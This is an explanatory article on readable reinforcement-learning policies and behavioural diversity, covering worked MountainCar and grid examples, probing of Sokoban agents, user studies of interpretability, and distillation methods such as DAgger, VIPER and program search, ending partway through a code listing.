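# Human-interpretable policies and behavioural diversity in reinforcement learning

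## What is a policy, and why can one task have many good ones?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. The system is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. The agent may be a program that plays chess, the controller of a walking robot, or a language model whose developers reward good answers. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation.

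Developers mostly judge a policy by the reward it collects, but people may not understand how a high-scoring policy works. It may also fail when something small changes, even if another policy with the same score would still work. Research on human-interpretable policies tries to make a policy's rule, or at least its behaviour, understandable to people. Research on behavioural diversity looks for several good policies that act differently, partly in the hope that one will still work when the others fail.

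### States, actions, rewards and returns

MountainCar is a small reinforcement learning task that researchers often use for testing. A car sits in a valley with a flag at the top of the right-hand hill, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. Here the state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The agent then takes an action: push left, push right, or neither. It receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. In MountainCar the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the flag, which ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task).

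The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward over the episode. Many definitions count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return in MountainCar is minus the number of steps. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report an average return of about −101 for one trained network, so its car takes about a hundred steps on average. It spends some of them rolling away from the flag, because it needs the speed it gains on the way back to climb the hill. When the return depends on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one.

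A policy for this task can be very short. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one twice. In the first listing the program loads a file and calls it for an action, so a reader sees nothing of the rule. The second listing sets the rule out as three scores, computed from the position p and the velocity v:

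- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The highest score wins. Take a car near the valley floor, at p = −0.5. If it is rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores come to about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes left. If it is rolling right at the same speed they come to −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the policy pushes right. A reader with a calculator soon has the trick: push the way the car is already going, as one does with a child on a swing. (Rolling right at almost top speed, the car coasts, because the middle score edges ahead.)

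### Why nobody can simply read a neural network

Most policies that reach high returns on harder tasks are neural networks, which turn the state into an action through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that series, called weights. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but there are a great many, and a single weight need not stand for anything a person would name. Printing out the arithmetic, which worked well for the car, would produce pages of sums without revealing the policy's strategy.

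Researchers can sometimes recover part of the rule. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies one network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found 59 that hold the planned path of a box or of the player. When they wiped what those channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%; doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. This is good evidence that they had found where the network stores its plan. But the work took a full-length paper on a single game, 21 channels still have no label, and the researchers describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering.

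A written-out rule can also be too hard for a reader to follow. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each path through it ends at a "leaf" that gives an action. Ringer and Tokic copied networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and found that even for an easy balancing task, the tree grew far larger than it needed to be. Their standard is that a policy should be "compact enough to read and simulate, not only explicit in form".

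### Two meanings of "human-interpretable"

The MountainCar rule is a readable policy because a person can follow it as written. Researchers also use "human-interpretable" to describe a pattern of behaviour that a person can identify and name by watching it. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in this second sense for the strategies of simulated football teams controlled by neural networks.

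People can recognise what a policy is doing without understanding its rule, and they can understand the rule without being able to describe the behaviour. For example, a spectator can recognise a passing move even if nobody understands the weights that produced it, and a ten-line program can make a robot twitch in a way that no spectator could describe. It matters which kind of understanding a researcher has shown, because a reader who can follow the rule can work out what the policy would do in a new situation, while a spectator knows only what it did in the situations that came up.

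Networks that behave identically can still differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then trained 100 networks to copy its actions, varying only the random starting weights. A verification program traced every situation that each network could reach and showed that 82 of the 100 behaved identically and were certain to finish the five jobs. Watching the taxi do those jobs would not distinguish these 82 networks, but fuel affected the output more strongly than the taxi's horizontal position in some of them and less strongly in others.

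### Seventy routes across a grid

The taxi networks all copied one way of doing the job, but most tasks allow several. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with five sample routes on a 5-by-5 grid, and school mathematics is enough to count all the possible routes.

An agent starts in the top-left cell and must reach the bottom-right one. It can move right or down, and each move costs 1. Its state is the cell it stands in. Every route has four moves right and four moves down, in some order, so the number of routes is the number of ways to place four rights among eight moves:

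8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

All 70 have a return of −8. Discounting does not separate them, since every route pays the same costs at the same times.

After four moves, the agent is always on the diagonal from the top-right corner to the bottom-left. The numbers of routes through the diagonal's five cells are 1, 16, 36, 16 and 1, which add up to 70. The centre cell has 36 routes through it, slightly more than half of the total, because there are six ways to reach it and six ways to go on to the goal.

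When several routes earn the same return, the return cannot determine which one a trained agent takes. The choice must depend on something incidental to the task, such as the random starting weights or the order in which the agent happened to try things. Taufeeque and colleagues found an example in their Sokoban network. They built a level with two equally good paths for a box, down then right or right then down. Both plans were active in the network's memory at first, and then one suppressed the other. The weights that select between competing plans are slightly stronger for "down" than for "right", and this broke the tie, although the reward favoured neither path.

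If an obstacle appears in the centre cell after training, a policy that moves right into that cell will keep trying to move right until the episode ends, because the agent's state contains only its own position. A spare policy would help if its route is different enough to avoid that cell.

One zigzag path goes right, down, right, down and so on, and another goes down, right, down, right. They meet at the start, the centre, the goal, and one cell on either side of the centre. At each of these cells except the goal, the first path goes right and the second goes down. A measure that counted such disagreements would rate the two policies as different as any two can be, even though the obstacle in the centre blocks both.

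Then take the two routes along the edges, one right along the top and down the far side, the other down first and then along the bottom. They disagree at only one shared cell, because the start is the only place they share before the goal. An obstacle in any single cell between start and goal can stop at most one of them. There are 23 cells where such an obstacle could go:

| | Two zigzags | Two edge routes |
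|---|---|---|
| Shared cells where they move differently | 4 | 1 |
| Obstacle positions that stop both | 3 | 0 |
| Obstacle positions that stop exactly one | 8 | 14 |
| Obstacle positions that stop neither | 12 | 9 |

Each of the four routes crosses seven cells between start and goal, so an obstacle placed at random blocks any given route with probability 7/23, or about 30%. The edge routes have an advantage only when someone keeps both. That advantage comes from where the routes go and has little to do with how often their actions differ.

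Whether a difference between policies helps also depends on what changes. Two obstacles, one in the top-right corner and one in the bottom-left, block both edge routes but leave both zigzags open. Calling a set of policies "diverse" therefore means little without knowing how the policies differ and which changes are likely.

Policies can differ even when they produce the same route, because a policy assigns a move to every cell, including cells the agent never enters. Sixteen cells of the grid offer a real choice, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies but only 70 routes, and 4,096 of those policies follow the top edge. These 4,096 look the same until something puts the agent on a cell off that route. Gross and colleagues found a similar effect with the taxis when they took five networks that had behaved identically over five jobs and raised the number of jobs to seven, which led to situations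 that the shorter task never reaches. One network still finished every time, while the others finished with probabilities of 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0.

### Near-optimal policies, populations and robustness

Exact ties like the 70 routes are common in puzzles and probably rare elsewhere. Researchers therefore work with near-optimal policies, whose return is within a stated margin of the best achievable. *What are my options?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction: a policy π qualifies at a state s if

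V^π(s) / V*(s) ≥ ε

where V^π(s) is the expected return from s under that policy, V*(s) is the best possible, and the user picks ε. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a similar limit, a parameter α between 0 and 1 that ties a whole set of policies to the optimal value.

Suppose the grid agent may also step left and up, and earns 20 for reaching the goal. The shortest routes now return 12, and a route with one backward step takes ten moves and returns 10, which is 83% of the best. This longer route counts as near-optimal if ε is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. Using a fraction only makes sense when returns are positive. Without the goal reward, the returns are −8 and −10, the ratio is 1.25, and the worse route would pass any test. For tasks that only have penalties, a margin in plain units ("at most two steps longer") is safer.

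A population is a set of policies trained or kept for the same task, so the two edge routes are a population of two. Lin, Huang and Tu (2023) use the word this way in *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processes*.

Robustness is how well a policy keeps performing when conditions differ from those in training, whether through damage, a new obstacle, altered rules or an unfamiliar partner. Measuring it requires a threshold for success. *AutoQD* (2025) tests populations of policies by changing the mass in a simulated task, and counts a policy as successful if its average return after the change is at least 90% of the best return in the original setting, or at least 70% under a looser threshold.

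Robustness can belong to a single policy or to a population. *AutoQD* states that many members of a diverse population are expected to do badly after a large change, and that only some need to do much better than the rest. On the grid, any one route stays open with 16 of the 23 possible obstacles, while in a population of the two edge routes, at least one stays open with all 23. A person or a program must notice the failure and switch to the other route. The agent in this example cannot see the obstacle. If the state included the obstacle's position during training, a single policy could learn to walk round it in all 23 cases.

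## What does it mean for a person to understand a policy?

Researchers call a policy "interpretable" when people can read its rule or when they can recognise its behaviour, often without saying which they mean. Lipton (2016) found the same problem across machine learning, where many papers claimed interpretability but few defined it. That paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several meanings of the word. It is mainly about supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, but its distinctions also apply to policies. They are still used, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which takes its categories from them.

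### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

A model is simulatable, in Lipton's sense, if a person given its parameters can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. A stricter version requires the person to take in the whole model at once. A decision tree can meet the first standard and fail the second. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, the largest size in Ringer and Tokic's experiments, contains 1,023 questions, but each decision passes through only ten of them. Most people could follow one decision in a minute or two, but few could keep the whole tree in mind and tell whether it ever pushes left near the flag.

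Lipton therefore argued that no format is interpretable in itself. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. People will disagree about how much time is "reasonable", but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition would keep their answers within several orders of magnitude of each other.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. Even a very small model can lack it. For example, a policy for MountainCar might push left if the velocity v is below zero and right otherwise. Suppose an engineer replaces the position p and the velocity with two new inputs, a = p + 10v and b = p − 10v, without telling the reader what a and b stand for. The policy now pushes left if a is less than b and right otherwise. Since a − b = 20v, it always chooses the same action as before, but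 the reader no longer has an intuitive explanation of its inputs.

A reader who is given a and b can predict every action correctly, but does not know that the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, and could not predict any action by looking at the car. This problem arises in practice when a network compresses a camera image into a few dozen unnamed numbers and a small decision tree chooses the action from them. The tree is short enough to read, but it tests quantities that mean nothing to the reader.

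Even when inputs have plain names, a reader who knows exactly what an input means can draw the wrong lesson from its weight. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk from vaccination and other inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning offers no such guarantee. Understanding the training procedure helps someone who must retrain a system repeatedly, but it reveals little about what a particular trained policy will do. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three properties. He classes people's accounts of their own actions as post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without showing how the decision was made.

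### How to test whether someone has understood

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treat a system as interpretable when people can understand an explanation or description of it. They argue that people need explanations when nobody has been able to write down everything that matters about a task. A complex system can fail in more situations than anyone can list, so a person has to judge its reasoning in advance. By that standard, understanding a policy should include being able to predict what it does in untested situations.

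"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes three levels of evaluation, two of which involve people. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which people who do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, use the model's explanations in their work. Researchers compare their results with those of people given explanations produced by other humans. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. In one such task, forward simulation, participants get an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output. In another, counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one.

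Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a proxy for human judgement, such as tree depth, program size or run time. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, a step that much of the research on readable policies has skipped. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

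### Reading the rule

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. The largest group of methods for explaining a whole policy makes the policy itself readable. The survey lists 54 works that learn such a policy directly and 34 that train a readable stand-in for an opaque one. Experiments on whether people can use these readable policies are much harder to find.

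In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) ran a forward-simulation test with 15 people. The policies were for cart pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each participant received a decision tree, a decision list (rules to try in order until one applies) and a neural network. For each policy, they saw five states, traced the calculation by hand and predicted the action. They then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. The researchers also timed them.

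Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The researchers had already reduced the network's weights to spare people the arithmetic, and when participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. Silva and colleagues based their conclusions on the ratings and times, not on the number of correct predictions. The study is therefore good evidence that people find small trees and lists quicker and less frustrating to use, but weaker evidence that they understand them better. With 15 people and one easy task, it is also too limited to show how far the advantage extends.

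Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what must be true of a system over time. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 at every moment from 470 to 491. Researchers have often presented such formulas as a readable way to describe what an autonomous system will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on people.

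They then tested it themselves, with 62 participants and a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it permitted a plan by which blue would lose. On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

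Participants leaned towards answering "valid", and when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

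In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the skill with active learning, a standard classroom method. Accuracy averaged 65%. Neither active learning alone nor active learning with feedback was significantly better than no active learning.

An STL specification only limits what the agent may do, so it is not quite a policy. A decision tree fixes one action for each state, which may make it easier to check. But the tasks also differed, because Silva's participants had to follow one path through a rule and Siu's had to consider everything a rule allows. Anyone who reads a policy to find out whether it is safe must also consider everything it allows. Being able to trace a decision, which is the easier part of simulatability, does not guarantee that they can do this.

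*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) measure both prediction and trust, using the same design, adapted in part from Kohler and colleagues. Participants see a moment from an Atari video game along with a readable policy, and work out by hand which action the policy would take. In a separate task, they watch clips of the original and the readable policy and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. Measuring prediction and trust separately is sensible because Siu's experts were confident even when they were wrong.

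### A language model in place of the reader

Human tests of programs are expensive because the participants need to know how to program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper substitute, the LINT score. One language model, the explainer, receives a program and a description of its programming language, and writes an account of the program in ordinary words. Another checks the account for programming jargon and sends it back if it finds any. A third, the reconstructor, sees only the account and the description of the language, and tries to write the program again. The score is

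LINT(π) = B(π, π′)

where π is the original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave on a scale from 0 to 1. For a strategy game, B can be the share of game states in which both choose the same action. The reconstructor makes five attempts and the best one counts. The ban on jargon matters because the explainer could otherwise dictate a neural network weight by weight, and a perfect copy would show nothing about whether the network is understandable.

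Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. GPT-4 rebuilt ten ordinary C programs perfectly but failed on all ten programs that solved the same problems and had won a contest for unreadable code. They then padded 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, with lines that left their behaviour unchanged. The rebuilt policies agreed with the originals on 94% of actions without padding, 87% with 10 added lines and 73% with 23. A different policy picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original on 73% of actions, so with 23 added lines the explanation did no better than a random pick on this measure.

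These results show that the score falls when someone makes a program harder to read in a known way, but no human readers took part, so it is still unclear whether the score tracks human understanding. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. A language model may draw on knowledge of strategy games that a beginner lacks. A stronger model than GPT-4 might also interpret the harder programs correctly, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read.

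The score can also miss a misunderstanding. In one example, the original program had the instruction to train workers in an inner loop, which gave it priority over other spending. The rebuilt program moved the instruction out of that loop, but the two programs still behaved identically by the measures used, because early in a match the player has nothing else to spend its resources on.

### Watching the policy act

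People who cannot read a policy's rule have to learn about the policy by watching episodes. They can watch only a few, so someone has to choose which ones.

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, summarises a policy by showing states in which a small change of action would strongly affect the total reward, together with the states around them (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, *REACT*, 2024). On a grid with holes, for example, a summary would show the agent beside a hole, where one wrong step loses the episode, rather than on open floor, where a wrong step wastes only a little time. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people in the original experiments preferred these summaries to explanations of the full policy, but that their confidence did not always match their assessments.

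HIGHLIGHTS draws on the agent's recorded runs, and a well-trained agent's runs consist mostly of situations it has met many times. Altmann and colleagues designed REACT to bring out the rest. It changes where an episode starts and searches for a small set of starts that lead to varied and unusual behaviour. It judges each episode by three quantities:

- local diversity, the share of all positions that the agent visits in the episode
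- global diversity, the distance between the episode's path and the most similar path already in the set
- certainty, the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took

Each episode has a value for local diversity and a value for certainty. Its total score is its global diversity plus the distance between this pair of values and the closest pair from any other episode in the set. Altmann and colleagues want to expose episodes with low certainty, because hesitation may point to a weakness. But the formula rewards certainty that differs from that of the other episodes, whether higher or lower.

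The search imitates evolution. REACT begins with ten random starting positions, runs the policy from each and scores the episodes. It then combines and randomly alters the positions to make new ones, keeps the ten with the highest scores, and repeats this for 40 rounds without changing the policy.

In one test the agent had to reach a target on an open grid, earning 50 for arriving and losing 1 per step. The researchers deliberately stopped its training early. From its usual start it reached the target in 16 steps, for a return of 34. It mostly did well from random starts too, but REACT found starts from which the agent never reached the target.

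The results for a simulated robot arm were more surprising. From the usual starting position, the three policies' average return improved slightly with longer training, from about −1.8 to −1.7 to −1.6. Random starting positions showed no informative difference between them. Under REACT, the returns became more variable with longer training and the median fell. Altmann and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the policy had adapted too closely to its training conditions.

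REACT can therefore reveal behaviour that ordinary test runs miss. Altmann and colleagues evaluated it with computed measures and without viewers, so their results don't show whether it helps people understand the policy. An extended version, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), reports that REACT's episodes on grids have higher "fidelity" than random ones. Fidelity here measures how widely the returns in a set of episodes are spread, not what people learn from watching them. Because the episodes are deliberately unusual, viewers can also infer little about how often such behaviour occurs. If three of ten clips end in failure, a viewer should not conclude that the policy fails 30% of the time.

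User studies show that well-chosen summaries can help people understand policies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people answered questions about teams of agents that divide up tasks. Summaries designed for the purpose led to better answers about how the agents coordinated than side-by-side graphs of each agent's policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies a comparison that matters when users help to train an agent. Participants gave feedback to an agent on a grid, then used different kinds of demonstration to compare its old and new policies.

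In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. Most of these explanations referred to a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers now in order to attack later. The researchers then built explanations of this form, which led to better results than two existing methods in a study with 90 people.

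*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) collected 363 explanations from people who were learning a robot's policy. Some participants copied what they had seen before. Others weighed the features of the environment and their costs, in effect trying to work out the robot's reward, and this reasoning helped them learn the policy.

A viewer who infers the purpose behind a policy's behaviour can predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen. For example, someone who realises that a robot avoids mud because mud lowers its return can guess its route on a new map. But a viewer can also make a mistake about the purpose that more of the same episodes would not correct. A person who repeatedly sees an agent follow the top edge of the 5-by-5 grid may conclude that it is avoiding something in the lower rows, although all 70 routes earn the same return. The episodes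 show what the policy did from particular starting positions, but any explanation of why it did so has to be tested in other situations.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search a network for information about what the agent will do next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. It was an open question whether the agent plans ahead or only follows a large collection of learned habits. Its memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

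Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan might look like. For each square, it could record whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers aren't known until the episode ends, so information about them in the agent's memory would be a prediction.

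To look for it, the researchers trained probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe takes the 32 numbers at one square, which form a vector g, and computes a score for each answer k:

score(k) = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of 32 weights the probe has learned for that answer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score, as in the MountainCar policy. It has only 160 weights (5 × 32), too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. As a check, the researchers trained other probes on the visible board instead of the agent's memory, and these did far worse. The memory therefore held information about future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

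The plan also developed over time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions improved over those rounds. Pictures of the decoded plans show routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels the agent seems to form a promising route and then replace it when it turns out to be blocked.

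The network might still store the information without using it. To test this, the researchers changed the memory by replacing g with g + w_k, which raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

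| Layer changed | Agent takes long route: probe vectors | Agent takes long route: random vectors | Box takes long route: probe vectors | Box takes long route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the short route. Their success varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors did better in every case, and by a very large margin in the third layer. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode, which neither watching the agent nor probing alone could have shown.

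The evidence covers only part of the policy. Bush and colleagues chose the two questions in advance, and a probe can find only what someone thought to look for, in a form simple enough for it to detect. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 hand-made ones. Many decoded plans had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The researchers decided against importance maps, which mark the parts of an input that influence a network, because reading them can be subjective (such maps have misled observers of Pong). Their own method depends less on the viewer's judgment, but it requires specialists with full access to the network. They also found evidence of planning in a differently built Sokoban network and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

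## How can reinforcement learning produce rules that people can read?

Researchers get readable policies in four main ways. They copy a trained neural network into a decision tree, search for a short program, train a tree directly by reward, or simplify an existing readable policy. Trees are the most common choice for copying. Of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that build a readable stand-in for an opaque policy, 17 produce decision trees and 5 produce programs.

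### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

Distillation starts with a trained network, the teacher, and fits a simpler policy to its actions. The obvious method, behavioural cloning, is to run the teacher, record each state and the action it took, and fit a tree to the records. Unlike a system that labels photographs, the tree determines its next inputs through its own actions, so one wrong action can lead to a state the teacher never visited. The records don't cover that state, so another mistake is likely.

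Suppose a copy chooses wrongly in 0.1% of the teacher's states and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the copy would make 0.1 of them per episode on average. If the first mistake makes every later action wrong too, the average is about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit. If the copy's error rate in the teacher's states is ε and the penalty per step is at most 1, the copy's total penalty over T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε.

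This drift appeared in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human steered, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. Extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were much alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the copy often got stuck when it was right up against one.

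DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is their remedy:

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a policy to the records.
3. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new policy to all the records so far, and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the policy that does best in a final check. The records contain the copy's mistakes and the teacher's corrections. On the floating track, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

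DAgger requires a teacher that can supply an action for any state, including unusual ones. This is tedious for a human driver but easy for a neural network, so DAgger suits distillation well.

### Saving the questions for the states that matter

DAgger tries to reduce the number of mistakes, regardless of how much reward each one loses. It guarantees that the copy earns at most roughly uTε less reward than the teacher, where ε is now the error rate in states that the copies themselves reach, and u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If the teacher could recover within a few steps, u is small. In cart pole, one bad push can drop the pole and lose all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain copying.

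Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on this by using more of what the teacher has learned. Many teachers estimate Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the teacher's policy throughout. Their method, VIPER, gives each recorded state the weight

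w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum runs over all available actions. The weight is the gap between the teacher's choice and the worst alternative. If a state has two actions with values of 10 and 9.9, its weight is 0.1. If the values are 10 and 0, the weight is 10.

The weights make little difference to a tree that is large enough to copy everything, but they matter a great deal to a small one. Suppose the records contain 100 states and the tree has room for only one question. In 90 routine states, the speed is low and a wrong action costs 0.1. The teacher goes left in the 40 of these where the position is below zero, and right in the other 50. In the 10 critical states, the position is above zero, the speed is high, the teacher goes left, and a wrong action costs 10. Two possible trees compare as follows:

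| Tree | Wrong in routine states | Wrong in critical states | Total mistakes | Total weight of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left if position is below zero, otherwise right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Left if speed is high, otherwise right | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 |

Plain DAgger would select the tree with 10 mistakes, which is wrong in every critical state, where a mistake does serious harm. VIPER would select a tree whose one question is about speed. It uses the same algorithm to fit the tree but first redraws the records at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the critical states go from 10% of the training data to about 92%.

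The weight is a little crude, because it always measures the loss from taking the worst action. A state with three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, and the tree may then use up a question separating the first two actions, which gains only 0.1.

On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a VIPER tree that won every point, while DAgger needed 7,967. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, could not reproduce this advantage on the original version of Pong, where the two methods' trees scored about equally well at the same size. The possible reasons they give include the kinds of question in their trees and how they limited tree size. VIPER's size advantage therefore seems to depend on the set-up. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov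 Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance.

An ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each node, but playing Pong depends on the distance between the paddle and the ball. Kohler and colleagues therefore let their trees also test the difference between any two inputs, and converted the finished tree into a Python program of if-else statements. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. Trees restricted to single inputs performed much worse, even with many nodes. The method failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

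### What VIPER proved about its trees

A tree with 769 nodes is too large to keep in mind, and the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757. They wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each, so software can check every state in a region at once, including states that no test run reaches.

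For Pong, they measured robustness only as how far all the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. They computed this distance at five randomly chosen states, which took under three seconds each. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The distance doesn't show whether the tree wins, and they could not prove that it does because they had no mathematical model of the game.

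They did have such a model for a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that got a perfect score in testing, but the verification program found a losing case: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two separate ways, by adding a question at the top of the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the program proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a minimum. This is probably the paper's best argument for readable policies, since testing had shown nothing wrong and adding one question was enough to repair the tree.

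The proofs for cart pole are weaker. A tree with one question and two leaves kept the pole up in every test, but the safety proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles back to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable, although both had perfect scores. So they extracted another tree, with a classical controller as the teacher, and proved it stable for states very close to upright, again with approximate physics.

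These proofs apply to the extracted tree, not to the teacher network, which may behave differently in important states. They therefore hold in use only if the tree replaces the network.

### Searching for a short program

A program can do things that are awkward for a decision tree, such as adding up past sensor readings. But the number of possible programs is enormous, and changing one symbol can turn a program that drives a car well into one that crashes it. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) made the search manageable for a car in a racing simulator called TORCS by defining a small programming language and a template, or "sketch", that restricted the search to programs with a promising structure. The template allowed if-else statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering, and left the conditions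 and numbers for the search to find.

Neurally directed program search (NDPS) begins by training a neural network to drive. It then looks for a program whose actions are close to the network's in a collection of recorded situations. In each round, it tries programs similar to the current one, tunes the numbers in them, and keeps the closest match. The new program drives a lap, and NDPS adds the situations it meets to the collection, labelled with the network's actions, as in DAgger. The search stops when the program's reward no longer improves.

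One of the acceleration policies it found has two branches that repeat the same formula with different targets. With the shared part written once, the policy is:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:  target = 0.44
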